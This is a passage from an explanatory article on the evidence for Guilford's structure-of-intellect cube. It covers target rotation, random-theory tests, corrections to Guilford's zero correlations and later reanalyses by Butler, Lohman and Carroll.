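Even the accepted solution was far from the first target. Letter Classification loaded 0.43 on CSC and at least 0.10 on eleven other factors. The target loadings averaged nearly 0.8, but the actual loadings on the predicted factors averaged only 0.47. The squares of those 43 loadings add up to 10.2, out of about 27 units of common variance. So more than 60% of the common variance came from loadings that were zero in the first target.

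By the 0.30 rule, though, the study did very well. Of the 43 tests, 41 met the threshold on their predicted factor, and only nine loadings on other factors met it. The next table lists every test that missed its predicted factor or also loaded on another one.

| Test | Predicted factor | Loading | Other factor | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-Group Exclusion | CSC | 0.20 | NSC | 0.41 |
| Restricted Figural Classifications | NFC | 0.19 | None | – |
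| Figure Exclusion | CFC | 0.44 | NFC | 0.38 |
| Figural Hierarchical Grouping | NFC | 0.41 | CFC | 0.42 |
| Multiple Figural Similarities | DFC | 0.35 | CFC | 0.35 |
| Multiple Grouping of Nonsense Words | DSC | 0.51 | CSC | 0.30 |
| Group Classification | NMC | 0.43 | CMC | 0.41 |
| Concept Grouping | NMC | 0.37 | CMU | 0.49 |
| Verbal Classification | CMC | 0.35 | NMC | 0.36 |
| Classified Information | MMC | 0.40 | CMC | 0.33 |

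Dunham and colleagues could explain nearly all of these results. They suggested that the words in Concept Grouping were too hard for some students, which would make it partly a vocabulary test. Verbal Classification was supposed to measure cognition, but people taking it sort words into one class, another class or neither, and the researchers decided that this resembled the sorting tasks they had written for convergent production. They admitted that they had no explanation for Restricted Figural Classifications, which loaded 0.29 on two symbolic factors, just below the level at which anyone would have had to interpret it.

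In the table of rotated loadings, about fifteen loadings of 0.29 appear on factors where the cube did not predict them, but only one such loading is 0.30 and none are 0.31 or 0.32. Loadings don't normally stop so abruptly at a round number. The researchers probably kept adjusting the target until as many unwanted loadings as possible fell below 0.30. They said they were revising the target, so this wasn't dishonest, but it makes the shortage of unwanted loadings much less impressive.

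The choice of 0.30 was also a convention. The researchers called loadings of that size "significant", but acknowledged elsewhere in the report that nobody had worked out how to test the statistical significance of loadings after this kind of extraction and rotation. A cutoff of 0.27 would have produced about fifty loadings on the wrong factors.

### Theories made at random

In a 1967 paper on subjectivity in factor analysis, Horn warned that an analyst who knows what to look for can rotate even factors from random numbers into apparent support for a theory. Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues examined how rotation takes advantage of chance in a 1969 study. They argued that factors from random data can have loadings large enough to interpret, and that the danger grows with more factors and fewer people.

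Guilford could fairly answer that the project's data were not random numbers, so in 1973 Horn and a colleague, J. R. Knapp, used data the project had collected to support the cube. They generated theories at random, built targets from these instead of the cube's predictions, and applied the same kind of rotation. The random theories received support comparable to the cube's. In Butler's summary, researchers with different hypotheses would write different targets and so get different results, and an arbitrary theory amounts to a random target.

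Horn and Knapp also wanted researchers to report both the share of predicted loadings that were confirmed and the share of "extras", or sizeable loadings that nobody predicted, in the total of predictions and extras. By the 0.30 rule, the 1966 study confirmed 41 of 43 predictions (95%) and had 9 extras, which made up 17% of the total of 52. These figures mean little until we know what a random theory would score on the same data.

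We can use the loadings before rotation to estimate roughly how high the tests would load if someone shuffled them among the sixteen factors and then applied target rotation. Nearly all the tests loaded positively on the first unrotated factor, typically at √(15.22/44) = 0.59. The best rotation would spread this factor roughly evenly over all sixteen. Whatever the assignment, every test would then load on its assigned factor at about 0.59/√16 = 0.15, which is already halfway to 0.30.

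The other fifteen unrotated factors provide the rest. Let r be the typical size of a test's loadings on these factors taken together (square them, add them up and take the square root). Let m be the number of factors and p the number of variables. By a standard result about random matrices, the best rotation towards a shuffled theory adds, on average, about

0.85 × r × √(m/p) = 0.85 × 0.52 × √(16/44) = 0.27

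to each predicted loading. The real figure would be slightly lower because the fifteen factors were not equally large. The total comes to just under 0.4, and roughly seven in ten tests would reach 0.30 on a factor that someone had picked for them by shuffling. Revising the target after each rotation would improve this further.

The formula also shows that the study was so exposed to the problem because it had fewer than three variables per factor. With ten, all else equal, the second part of the gain would drop from 0.27 to 0.14.

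By this estimate, the cube did better than a random theory in the 1966 study. Its average predicted loading was 0.47, against a little less than 0.4 for a random theory, and 95% of its predictions were confirmed, against perhaps 70%. So the data probably contained some of the structure Guilford expected. But the advantage is much smaller than "41 out of 43" suggests, and it could have explanations other than a separate ability for each cell.

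Alternatively, some tests of the same cell may have been nearly the same test. On the factor for memory for symbolic classes, Memory for Nonsense Word Classes had a loading of 0.82 and Memory for Word Classes had one of 0.63. These were the two highest loadings on any factor for classes, apart from one for the Utility Test. Both tests show people groups of letter strings that share a spelling feature and then check whether they recognise the feature in new strings. Dunham and colleagues themselves suspected that this obvious similarity had inflated the loadings.

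Guilford's theory would fit better than random theories even if the additive model were true. Two tests of the same cell would then share all three parts of their scores, while tests of different cells would share at most two. Tests of the same cell would therefore tend to correlate most strongly, and target rotation could gather them on their predicted factors even if no ability were specific to that cell. A theory with 120 abilities therefore has to fit better than a simpler theory that predicts the same clusters, as well as better than random theories.

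### Guilford's defence of his rotations

Guilford replied to Horn and Knapp in 1974, and they answered the same year with "Thirty wrongs do not make a right". The Dutch psychologist J. J. Elshout and two colleagues added a comment in 1975. Elshout later co-wrote *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence*.

Researchers argued for target rotation partly because they were dissatisfied with the alternatives. Dunham and colleagues discussed several studies of learning from Princeton University that had used automatic rotation, which turns the axes until some numerical measure of simplicity is as high as possible. This requires no theory, so two researchers with the same factors and the same measure will get the same result. Dunham and colleagues called these methods "blind" and complained that the resulting factors were hard to match with known ones, which they blamed partly on the rotation and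 partly on the choice of tests.

This is a reasonable complaint. The simplest-looking position of the axes may not correspond to anything in the mind, and a small change in the test battery can move it. A researcher who has good evidence for certain abilities from other sources can reasonably use target rotation to describe new data in terms of them. It becomes a problem only when the researcher presents the result as new evidence for those abilities, because the method would have produced something similar for other abilities too.

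Guilford's 1972 article on Thurstone's primary abilities helps to explain why the project extracted so many factors. According to Butler, Guilford accepted some of Thurstone's factors, such as verbal comprehension and word fluency, as single abilities, but regarded others, including space, rote memory and induction, as mixtures of two or more. An analyst who extracts too few factors will get mixtures, because seven factors, for example, can't separate fifteen abilities.

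But extracting too many factors also causes problems. Rotation towards a target gives each surplus factor some loadings, and if no ability is left to account for, those loadings will reflect whatever else is in the data, including chance error and the peculiarities of two similar tests. Guilford's argument shows that seven factors might be too few for some battery, but not that sixteen was right for this one.

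The better argument is that many of the factors had appeared before. Dunham and colleagues listed four earlier reports of a factor for the cognition of semantic classes and four of a factor for their divergent production. The first report of each dates from 1954. All these reports preceded Cliff's procedure, and the first ones also preceded the cube, so neither a computer target nor the cube could have produced the two factors. The researchers first called the divergent-production factor "spontaneous flexibility".

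Most of the record is weaker than this. Several of the factors for classes had been reported only once before, and every report on the list came from the Aptitudes Research Project. Once the cube existed, the researchers rotating factors by hand also knew which ones to expect. Horn and Knapp's title states the obvious objection to counting such studies. Thirty successes are not much better evidence than one if each study used a method that could hardly fail.

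Horn and Knapp seriously weakened Guilford's evidence, but they did not show that the cube was false. When a random theory passes the same test, the test is too easy, but a true theory would pass it too. Anyone who believed in the cube because of these rotations should return to roughly the opinion they would have had without them. Other reasons for believing in a particular factor, such as its appearance before anybody had predicted it, are unaffected.

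A useful test must give the theory a real chance of failing. Later studies did this with confirmatory factor analysis. Another way is to run random theories through the whole procedure, including the revisions of the target, and report their results alongside the cube's. The same comparison would make sense for anyone who rotates AI benchmark scores towards a predicted pattern.

### Scores that took no part in the rotation

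The 1966 study also included a third kind of test, which attracted less attention than the factors. Besides the 43 tests, the students did three learning tasks, one each with figural, symbolic and semantic material. In each task they had to discover four concepts by trial and error over 96 trials. In the symbolic task, for instance, they saw a nonsense word on each page, decided whether it belonged to A, B, C or D, and found the answer on the next page. One concept was words with a repeated letter, and another was words that began with a vowel.

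The researchers fixed the factors using only the ordinary tests, then calculated how each of these learning scores loaded on them. They therefore could not rotate the axes to make the learning scores fit the theory. Dunham and colleagues predicted from the cube that factors for symbolic classes would matter most in the symbolic task, factors for semantic classes in the semantic task, and so on.

The results were mixed. The researchers divided each task into twelve stages of eight trials and averaged the loadings over the stages. In the semantic task, the average loading was 0.06 on the cognition of semantic classes but 0.16 on the cognition of *symbolic* classes. In the symbolic task, the cognition of symbolic classes averaged only 0.02, and its loadings were negative in the early stages, as if the ability made learning harder. Memory for semantic classes, which ought to have been less relevant,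 averaged 0.17. However, the highest average in the symbolic task was 0.18, for the divergent production of symbolic classes, as the cube would predict.

At the end of each task, the students also tried to describe the four concepts in words, and their scores for these descriptions fitted the cube better. In the semantic task, the largest loading was 0.41, on the cognition of semantic classes. In the symbolic task, it was 0.32, again on the divergent production of symbolic classes.

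Dunham and colleagues suggested that the students were translating. Someone who is better with meanings than with letters might turn a symbolic problem into a verbal one, and a long learning task allows more opportunity for this than a short test. This is plausible, since people do something similar when they make up a phrase to remember a string of letters. But the researchers proposed it only after seeing the results, and if people can switch freely from one content to another, it is harder to tell which cell a task belongs to.

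With 177 students, a loading of 0.06 is not clearly different from one of 0.16, so this is weak evidence either way. But the results still differ considerably from those for the ordinary tests, where the researchers could rotate towards their predictions and confirmed 41 of 43. Without that freedom, they often found that the factor with the right content had no higher loading than one with the wrong content.

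## Whether the abilities were uncorrelated

Cliff's procedure kept the axes at right angles, so target rotation gave Guilford uncorrelated factors even if the abilities themselves were correlated. He therefore looked for other evidence of independence in the raw correlations between tests. In 1964 he published a review of 7,082 correlations that the project had accumulated over about fifteen years, and concluded that a sizeable minority of them might be zero. Arthur Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, a book-length defence of the general factor, gives the share as about 24%. Guilford's own later figure was 18%. According to Jensen, Guilford's finding was for many years the chief evidence against a general factor.

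### What a true zero would mean

If every test has a positive loading on a general factor, every pair should correlate. Two tests that load 0.5 and 0.4 on it should correlate 0.20 from that source alone, and any narrower ability they share would normally add to this. If two tests have a true correlation of zero, at least one of them does not depend on the general factor, unless some other influence happens to cancel its effect. Barring such cancellation, even a few true zeros would show that the factor is not completely general.

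Guilford's figure for zero correlations, taken at face value, is compatible with a general factor that nine tests in ten share. Suppose that 9.4% of tests don't depend on the factor and correlate with no other test, while the other 90.6% all correlate with one another. Both tests then come from the larger group in 0.906 × 0.906 = 82% of pairs, and the correlations in the other 18% are zero.

Correlations between tests from different cells are hard to reconcile with the cube's uncorrelated abilities. The 43 tests in the 1966 study of classes form 903 pairs, only 44 of which come from the same cell. If each test measured only its own cell's ability, and the abilities were uncorrelated, the other 859 correlations (95%) would be zero apart from sampling error. Guilford could reply that few tests are pure and that impure tests correlate because they share some minor ability. That may be true,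 but then we can't tell directly from the correlations between tests whether the abilities are correlated.

### How a real correlation can look like zero

A test score contains some chance error, which is unrelated to anything else. The error makes the scores vary more without making them vary together, so it lowers their correlation. If the reliabilities of two tests are r₁₁ and r₂₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

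If two tests each have a reliability of 0.50 and their true correlation is 0.50, their observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.25. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities recovers the true correlation. Psychologists call this correcting for attenuation.

The other problem is that the people tested may be too similar. Suppose a service admits people according to their scores on one test, and the spread (standard deviation) of those scores among the people admitted is u times the spread among all applicants. Let r be the correlation among the applicants. If the relation between the tests is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, selection leaves the slope and the scatter alone. It only reduces the part of the second test's variance that the first test predicts, from r² to u²r². The correlation among the people admitted is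 then

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

When r is 0.50 and u is 0.50, this is 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28. Selection this severe is not unusual. Admitting only the top quarter of applicants on a test roughly halves the spread of scores, and admitting the top half reduces it by about 40%.

Selection on a total score can even make a positive correlation negative, as in the last row of the table. Among people with roughly the same total on two tests, someone who did better on one must have done worse on the other.

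| What happens to a true correlation of 0.50 | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| Both tests have a reliability of 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both tests have a reliability of 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Selection halves the spread on one test | 0.28 |
| Selection halves the spread on one ability, and both tests have a reliability of 0.50 among the people selected | 0.14 |
| Selection on the total of two tests halves the spread of the total | −0.14 |

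Selection also lowers a test's reliability, because it reduces the real differences between people but not the chance error. A test with a reliability of 0.90 among all applicants would have a reliability of only 0.60 in a group with half the spread of scores, assuming the test was not used to select the group.

Guilford's data were vulnerable to both problems. Many of the project's samples were officer candidates or air cadets, whom the armed services had already selected. Butler cites Philip Vernon, a British psychologist who put a general factor at the top of a hierarchy of abilities. Vernon urged caution about Guilford's factors because so many of them came from restricted military samples.

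The cube also encouraged short tests, because a battery that covers many cells leaves little time for each. In the 1966 study, 43 tests and three learning tasks had to fit into nine hours, an average of less than twelve minutes each. The estimated reliability was 0.30 for Naming Meaningful Trends, on which students averaged about four points, and 0.32 for Group Classification. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, Naming Meaningful Trends would have to be about four times as long to reach a reliability of 0.63.

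Sampling error can then hide the correlation that remains. The 1953 reasoning study had 144 officer candidates, and in a group of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significantly greater than zero at the usual 5% level. If selection and unreliability had reduced a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.14, as in the fourth row of the table, the researchers would have had only about an even chance of distinguishing it from zero.

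### Correcting Guilford's 7,082 correlations

Citing George Alliger's 1988 re-examination of Guilford's count, Jensen reports that the 7,082 correlations follow a normal distribution, with no more zero and negative values than chance error would produce. After corrections for unreliability and restricted range, the mean correlation is 0.45 and all are above zero.

The mean correlation is easy to believe. If two abilities correlate at 0.45, the spread on one is reduced by a quarter, and both are measured with tests whose reliability is 0.50 in the remaining group, the expected correlation is 0.18. If every pair of tests had that expected correlation and each study had 200 people, nearly a fifth of the observed correlations would not be significantly greater than zero. That is about the share Guilford reported, even though none of the true correlations would be zero. These numbers are only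 an illustration, but none of the assumptions is extreme.

The two formulas above cannot justify the word "all", because neither can turn a negative correlation into a positive one. The claim must rest on the allowance for sampling error, or on a correction for selection by some other measure. It is therefore better read as an estimate of how the underlying correlations are distributed than as a finding about each of the 7,082 pairs.

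Jensen also blames some of the low correlations on tests of divergent thinking, which he does not count as tests of ability. Guilford would have had good reason to object, since divergent production is one of the cube's five operations. If defenders of g exclude tests that don't fit their own definition of ability, the rule that all abilities correlate becomes much less interesting.

Several years before Guilford's death, Jensen told him about large correlations between tests that differed in operation, content and product. Guilford replied that they were probably due to poor control of age and to samples that mixed groups, such as different races or social classes. Mixing groups can indeed raise correlations, which is the reverse of the problem with officers. If two abilities are uncorrelated within each of two equally large groups, but one group averages one standard deviation higher on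 both, the correlation in the combined sample will be 0.20.

Jensen answered that the tests remained highly correlated when these variables were strictly controlled. Guilford's remark had also led him to look at correlations within families, where brothers and sisters have the same race and social class, and he found that these were about the same as in the general population. This is a good answer to the point about race and class, and Guilford's explanation is therefore unlikely to account for most of the correlation.

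But Guilford had noticed a real pattern among able people. *The g Factor* also reports that tests correlate less, on average, in the upper half of the IQ distribution than in the lower half, even though both halves have the same range and variance of scores. Some of the weak correlations among officers may therefore reflect how abilities are related in officers, and not just how the services selected them. The formula for restricted range doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the same relation at every level of ability.

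### The correlations in Guilford's own data

The 1966 study is better than the military samples for finding uncorrelated abilities, because its 177 students came from an ordinary high school. Dunham and colleagues printed the whole correlation table, and almost every pair of tests in it correlates positively. If 859 of the 903 correlations had a true value of zero, we would expect about 430 of those 859 to be negative. One exception is the correlation of −0.01 between Memory for Word Classes and Naming Meaningful Trends, which is the least reliable test in the study.

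The test Naming Meaningful Trends has an average correlation of 0.17 with the other 42 tests, and 12 of those correlations are not significantly greater than zero at the 5% level. Someone looking at this test alone might well conclude, as Guilford did, that it measured an independent ability. But its reliability is only 0.30, so it could hardly correlate strongly with anything. Its correlation with Group Classification, which has a reliability of 0.32, is 0.18. Even if the two tests measured the same thing, we would expect a correlation of only √(0.30 × 0.32) = 0.31. Correcting for attenuation gives 0.18 / 0.31 = 0.58. This estimate is very rough because the correction also multiplies the sampling error, and with 177 students the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.

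More reliable tests give clearer evidence. The Ship Destination Test, which measures the cognition of semantic systems (CMS), has the highest estimated reliability in the study, at 0.87. It correlates 0.59 (0.75 after correction) with Figure-Concept Grouping, a test of the convergent production of figural classes (NFC), although the two tests share no operation, content or product. The two tests of memory for semantic classes (MMC) belong to the same cell but correlate only 0.21 (0.29 after correction). These pairs are extreme cases, but Guilford's model predicts that the second pair would correlate more strongly than the first.

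Some correlations do stay close to zero after correction. Sentence Classification tests cognition of semantic classes, and Multiple Grouping tests divergent production of them. The two correlate 0.03, or 0.05 after correction. The Utility Test, another test of divergent production, correlates 0.08 with Restricted Symbolic Classifications, or 0.12 after correction. Any true zeros in these data are probably between tests of divergent production and tests with one right answer. A larger sample would be needed to settle this, and there are only a few such pairs, far fewer than 859.

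The general pattern is also obvious in the unrotated factors. The first factor accounts for 15.22 units of variance and the second for only 1.95. Most tests load at least 0.50 on the first factor, including Verbal Classification at 0.76, but Naming Meaningful Trends loads only 0.28. Two tests with typical loadings of 0.59 would have a correlation of 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35 from this factor alone.

It may seem odd that rotation could turn such data into sixteen uncorrelated factors without changing the fit. The explanation is that many small loadings can replace one large one. Suppose two tests from different cells each load 0.47 on their own factor and 0.12 on each of the other fifteen. Their correlation is

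2 × 0.47 × 0.12 + 14 × 0.12² = 0.31

The loadings of 0.12 are well below 0.30, so the researchers would not have interpreted them, and each test would appear to measure one ability. Yet the two tests correlate only because of these small loadings. The rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated only by moving what the tests have in common into loadings that the researchers would ignore.

Guilford could have accepted all this without believing in a single mental power. Thomson's sampling model, for example, explains positive correlations without a general ability. In this model, each test draws on a random selection of many independent elements. If two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂), so two tests that each use 35% of them should correlate at 0.35. Jensen objects that the model does not explain why abstract puzzles with little content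 correlate so well with vocabulary, which seems to draw on quite different elements. But the sampling model and the theory of a general ability both predict positive correlations between nearly all tests, which is incompatible with tests that measure separate, uncorrelated abilities.

### What Guilford changed in 1981

Butler reports that by 1981 Guilford no longer insisted that the factors be uncorrelated. The revised theory's 150 cells sat below 85 second-level factors (25 + 30 + 30), one for each pair of categories from different axes, and 16 third-level factors (5 + 5 + 6), one for each category.

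This was a substantial concession, because Guilford had treated a correlation between cells as a sign of impure tests or mixed samples, and the theory now predicted correlations between cells with a letter in common. Jensen's statement that the theory has no place even for second-order factors is therefore true only of the earlier version. But Guilford still treated the cells as distinct abilities, and he still had no factor above the sixteen categories that would influence every test.

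The revision explains why cells that share a category should correlate, but not why cells that share none also do. We can check this roughly by grouping the other 42 tests in the 1966 study by how many categories they share with the Ship Destination Test.

| Categories shared with the Ship Destination Test | Number of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.37 |
| One | 19 | 0.37 |
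| Two | 5 | 0.44 |
| All three | 1 | 0.60 |

The correlations rise a little when two categories match and are highest for the test from the same cell, which gives the cube some support. But most of the correlation remains even when no category matches. If the sixteen broad factors were uncorrelated, and each test depended only on its own three categories and the pairs and cells they form, the correlations in the first row should be close to zero.

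Guilford could have dealt with this by letting the sixteen broad factors correlate as well. Since nearly all the correlations between tests are positive, the correlations between these factors would presumably be mostly positive too, and factoring them would produce a general factor at the top. Thurstone had already taken this approach with the primary abilities, but Guilford's revision stopped one level below a general factor.

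## Which parts of the cube survive reanalysis

After Guilford added broad factors for operations, contents and products above the cells, the cells were no longer clearly necessary. Later researchers reanalyzed the Aptitudes Research Project's correlations using methods that could reject a theory, and others built rival schemes from new data.

### One score, two formulas

In the cell model, a person's score on a vocabulary test, which belongs to CMU, is

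x = λ·f(CMU) + e

where f(CMU) is the person's position on the factor for that cell. The additive model puts three broad factors in its place:

x = a·f(cognition) + b·f(semantic) + d·f(units) + e

The weights a, b and d can differ from test to test. Butler calls the cell model multiplicative, meaning that it has 5 × 4 × 6 factors, but neither formula multiplies one ability by another.

The models disagree about groups of four cells in which two operations meet two products. Suppose all the weights are 1, and someone has a position of 1 on cognition, −1 on evaluation, 0.5 on semantic content, 0 on units and 0.5 on relations. Leaving out e, the additive model gives these scores:

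| | Units | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Evaluation | −0.5 | 0 |

This person scores 2 points higher on cognition than on evaluation, whatever the product. In the cell model the four scores could take any values, so someone might be better at recognising words than judging them, but worse at recognising relations than judging them.

Guilford's claim that each cell is a distinct ability therefore comes down to a fourth term:

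x = a·f(cognition) + b·f(semantic) + d·f(units) + λ·f(CMU) + e

If λ is zero, nothing is specific to the cell. Testing whether it is zero requires at least two tests per cell and complete groups of crossed cells. If a battery's only evaluation tests are tests of EMI (evaluation of semantic implications), an evaluation factor can't be distinguished from an EMI factor.

For the whole cube, the additive model is much simpler than the cell model. With two tests for each of the 120 cells, the cell model has 240 loadings and 7,140 correlations between factors, while the additive model has 720 loadings but only 105 correlations. In a small battery, the cell model can be simpler.

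### Reanalyses before 1990

Harris and Harris reported in 1970 that several of Guilford's factors often merged into one. But Kelderman, Mellenbergh and Elshout had success with correlated Guilford factors in their 1981 study. So by the early 1980s there was evidence that the cube had too many factors, but also that its categories were not arbitrary.

Butler reports that Khattab, Michael and Hocevar then looked at the broad factors. They used the correlations among 46 of the project's tests, chosen to emphasise transformations, to compare four models: one with all five operations, one that merged cognition with convergent production, one with only semantic and symbolic content, and one with a single factor for transformations. The five operations were hard to tell apart, and cognition and convergent production were especially closely related. Semantic and symbolic content were fairly distinct.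 This agrees with the pattern of misplaced tests in the 1966 study of classes.

A second study by Khattab and colleagues, in 1987, gave the cells more support. It kept 35 of 47 tests, so that every factor had at least three, and compared eleven correlated cell factors with a single factor and with a randomly generated set of factors. The random set was a sensible addition after Horn and Knapp's success with random theories. The eleven factors were distinguishable. But these tests also concentrated on transformations, so the cells differed mostly in operation and content, and the factors might have been distinguishable simply because operations and contents are. None of the study's four models was additive.

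### Butler's comparison of the models

Butler fitted both kinds of model to parts of three of the project's batteries. The batteries came from studies of problem solving in naval air cadets and officer candidates, symbolic evaluation in high-school seniors, and memory for meaning in eleventh-graders.

The table gives chi-square for each model, with its degrees of freedom in brackets. Chi-square measures how far the observed correlations are from those the model implies. If the model is true, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom. These are the number of correlations minus the number of loadings and factor correlations that can be adjusted to fit the data.

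| Model | 219 cadets, 22 tests | 225 seniors, 13 tests | 175 eleventh-graders, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated cells | 857 (216) | 281 (60) | 683 (175) |
| One general factor | 587 (209) | 217 (65) | 439 (170) |
| Correlated cells | 312 (193) | 84 (54) | 236 (159) |
| Additive model | 184 (159) | 64 (26) | 122 (112) |

(For the last entry, the text of the thesis gives 117 degrees of freedom and its table gives 112. Only 112 agrees with the probability that Butler reports.)

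The model with uncorrelated cells fit worst on all three data sets, much worse than even a single general factor. Guilford's rotated solutions had kept small loadings on other factors. Butler set nearly all of these to zero, which left almost nothing to connect tests of different cells. The results make it very unlikely that the tests are pure and the abilities are also uncorrelated.

One general factor isn't enough either. Replacing it with correlated cells lowers chi-square by 275 for the cadets while using only 16 degrees of freedom, and the improvements on the other two data sets are also far larger than chance would produce. For the seniors, Butler also tried putting a general factor above the battery's four cells. This raised chi-square from 84 to 112 and removed only two adjustable parameters, so the general factor did not fully explain the correlations among the cells, and Spearman's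 tetrad equation failed for abilities as it had for tests.

The additive model has the lowest chi-square in every column, but it also has the most adjustable numbers. For the seniors it uses 52 to fit 78 correlations, while the correlated cells use 24. Each adjustable number lowers chi-square by about 1 even when it fits only noise. A common correction, Akaike's information criterion, adds 2 to chi-square for each one. After this correction, the additive model is ahead by 61 for the cadets and by 20 for the eleventh-graders, but the correlated cells are ahead by 36 for the seniors.

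The additive model fits the data to within sampling error for the cadets (p = 0.088) and the eleventh-graders (p = 0.247), but not for the seniors. The correlated-cells model doesn't fit that closely for any of the three groups. Butler nevertheless used approximate measures of fit to conclude that the correlated cells were a plausible explanation. One of these measures, the normed fit index, is the proportion by which a model reduces the chi-square of a model without factors. The correlated cells scored 0.77, 0.90 and 0.85, meeting the usual standard of 0.90 in only one group.

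### A selection that favoured Guilford

Even these scores overstate the support for the cells. Butler used only studies whose results had supported the factors Guilford predicted. The reanalysis covered 55 of the 159 variables and 15 of the 51 factors in the three studies. Each test had to load at least 0.30 on its factor in Guilford's solution. When a test had loaded on a factor other than the one Guilford predicted, Butler assigned it to the factor it had loaded on.

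Butler made some of these choices to avoid factors that might have been confounded with something else, and because a model needs at least two tests per factor. But the loadings used to assign tests to factors came from the same people whose correlations were then used to test the model, so the pattern was not really fixed in advance. A fairer test of the model would have kept Guilford's original predictions, or used the observed placements to predict the correlations in a new sample.

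The bias makes the failure of uncorrelated cells more convincing, because they lost to a single factor even on data chosen to suit them. But it makes the success of correlated cells less convincing. They beat the theories of Thurstone and Raymond Cattell, for instance, but Guilford had picked the tests, and Butler the studies, for agreeing with Guilford's model rather than with those theories.

To get the additive model to fit, Butler also removed the evaluation factor for the seniors and the classes factor for the eleventh-graders. Dropping evaluation is odd because it was the subject of the seniors' study. Without one of its categories, the model no longer quite represents the theory being tested.

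### Why the additive model's success says little about cells

There is a bigger problem with treating the bottom row of the table as a victory over the cells. These are the cells in each battery:

| People | Cells |
|---|---|
| Cadets | CMU, CMR, CMC, DMR, EMI, NMI |
| Seniors | CSU, ESU, MSI, NSI |
| Eleventh-graders | MMU, MMR, MMI, DMC, DMI |

None of the batteries contains a complete group of four crossed cells. The cadets took tests of CMR and DMR, for example, but comparing cognition with divergent production across two products would also have required tests of DMU or DMC.

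Many categories therefore occur in only one cell. In the cadets' battery, only EMI involves evaluation, only NMI involves convergent production, only DMR involves divergent production, only CMU involves units and only CMC involves classes. For these five of the six cells, the additive model can use the category's factor as though it were a factor for the cell. In the seniors' battery, every operation occurs in only one cell. The two models differ much less on these batteries than their formulas suggest.

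The eleventh-graders' battery comes closest to a real test of the additive model. Without the factor for classes, three of its five cells shared all their categories with other cells, and the model still fitted well. This is slight evidence for the model, but not enough to reject cell-specific abilities.

Each battery also has only one kind of content, semantic for the cadets and the eleventh-graders and symbolic for the seniors. The content factor therefore affects every test in a battery, which makes it in effect a general factor, as Butler recognised. Part of the additive model's advantage may come from having a general factor as well as narrower ones. Because content never varies within a battery, these data can't show whether the content axis is right.

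### Figural tests: twenty-two factors or a dozen

Guilford and colleagues published a much larger test of the figural cells in 1968. They gave 72 tests to architecture students in Chicago. They then used Cliff's procedure to rotate the factors towards the cube's predictions, revised the target seven times and adjusted some of the axes by hand. They reported finding 22 of the factors they had predicted and one they had not.

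The psychologist David Lohman reanalysed these data at Stanford in *Spatial Ability* (1979). He selected 44 tests as the best representatives of the 22 factors, mostly on Guilford's own recommendations. Although this selection favoured the cube too, ten or twelve familiar factors were enough to account for the correlations. The largest was a spatial factor. Others included vocabulary, visual memory, and the ability to recognise an object from an incomplete picture, which Thurstone had called closure speed.

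Lohman considered the objection that extracting a dozen factors had hidden the rest, and repeated the analysis with 22. Two tests represented each cell, so the cube predicted 22 pairs. In four of the pairs, both tests loaded on the same factor. Three of these matched factors that other researchers already knew (vocabulary, CMU; closure speed, CFU; and visual memory, MFS). In the fourth, people had to continue a circle in one test and a line in the other, and the tests were so alike that Lohman suspected they measured skill at that type of item. Thirteen of the 22 factors had only one or two tests each, and none of the pairs among them matched a cell.

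This rotation also kept the factors uncorrelated and ignored theory, so Dunham and colleagues would have had reason to call it "blind". But Lohman also used cluster analysis, which groups the most strongly correlated tests without any rotation. Many of the same groups appeared, and most did not follow the cube. A better reason for caution is that the architecture students were highly selected. Several tests were too easy for them, so a factor missing here might exist among people in general.

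The divergent production tests separated from all the others and clustered among themselves by content, figural or semantic, not by product. For instance, tests of DMU and DMI grouped together although they differ in product.

Lohman's main objection to the cube was that it treats all cells as equal. In these data, completing a series of figures (CFR) and imagining how folded paper will look when unfolded (CFT) had high loadings on the general factor, while divergent-production tests had low ones. The cube doesn't explain why some tests correlate with nearly all the others and some with only one or two. Humphreys had suggested in 1962 that the cube could become a hierarchy, with contents as broad abilities, operations below them and products at the bottom. Lohman thought this would not work, because cells such as CFR and CFT belonged near the top. He recommended keeping some of Guilford's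 categories, such as divergent production and behavioral content, but abandoning the cube.

### Carroll's three levels

In *Human cognitive abilities*, Carroll (1993) carried out a far more extensive reanalysis, covering more than 460 data sets from seventy years of research. He arranged the factors in three levels instead of starting from a grid. A general factor is at the top, a few broad abilities are in the middle, and many narrow ones are at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar relations), crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills), memory, visual perception and the retrieval of ideas.

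Some of the abilities in Carroll's hierarchy resemble parts of the cube. Memory is one of Guilford's operations, the retrieval of ideas is close to divergent production, and visual perception is similar to figural content. But the cube puts operations and contents on separate axes, so that every test has one of each, while Carroll's hierarchy puts them in a single list. A test of memory for pictures therefore has an obvious place in the cube, whereas to place it in the hierarchy, researchers have to use correlations to find out whether it belongs mainly with memory or with visual perception.

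The hierarchy is less elegant than the cube and harder to refute, because it has no empty cells and does not predict that every possible combination will be an ability. It also rejects the main features of Guilford's original theory. In the hierarchy, there is a general factor, abilities differ in breadth, and narrow abilities correlate because they share broader factors. *The three stratum theory of cognitive abilities* (1993), a study from Virginia Tech, found support for the hierarchy in at least one early test by another method, confirmatory factor analysis.

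Starting in 1997, Kevin McGrew combined Carroll's hierarchy with Cattell and Horn's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Carroll and Horn disagreed about the top level, because Horn's version of the theory had no general factor.

### The Berlin model

The German psychologist Adolf Otto Jäger kept Guilford's idea of crossing the axes but made the grid much smaller. His Berlin model of 1982 crosses four operations (reasoning, memory, creativity and perceptual speed) with three contents (verbal, numerical and figural), which makes 12 cells. It has a general factor above the operations and contents, and it omits Guilford's products. Jäger used the cells to classify tasks and, unlike Guilford, did not regard them as abilities. Each task depends on an operation and a content, whose effects add together, so the model has seven broad factors below the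 general one.

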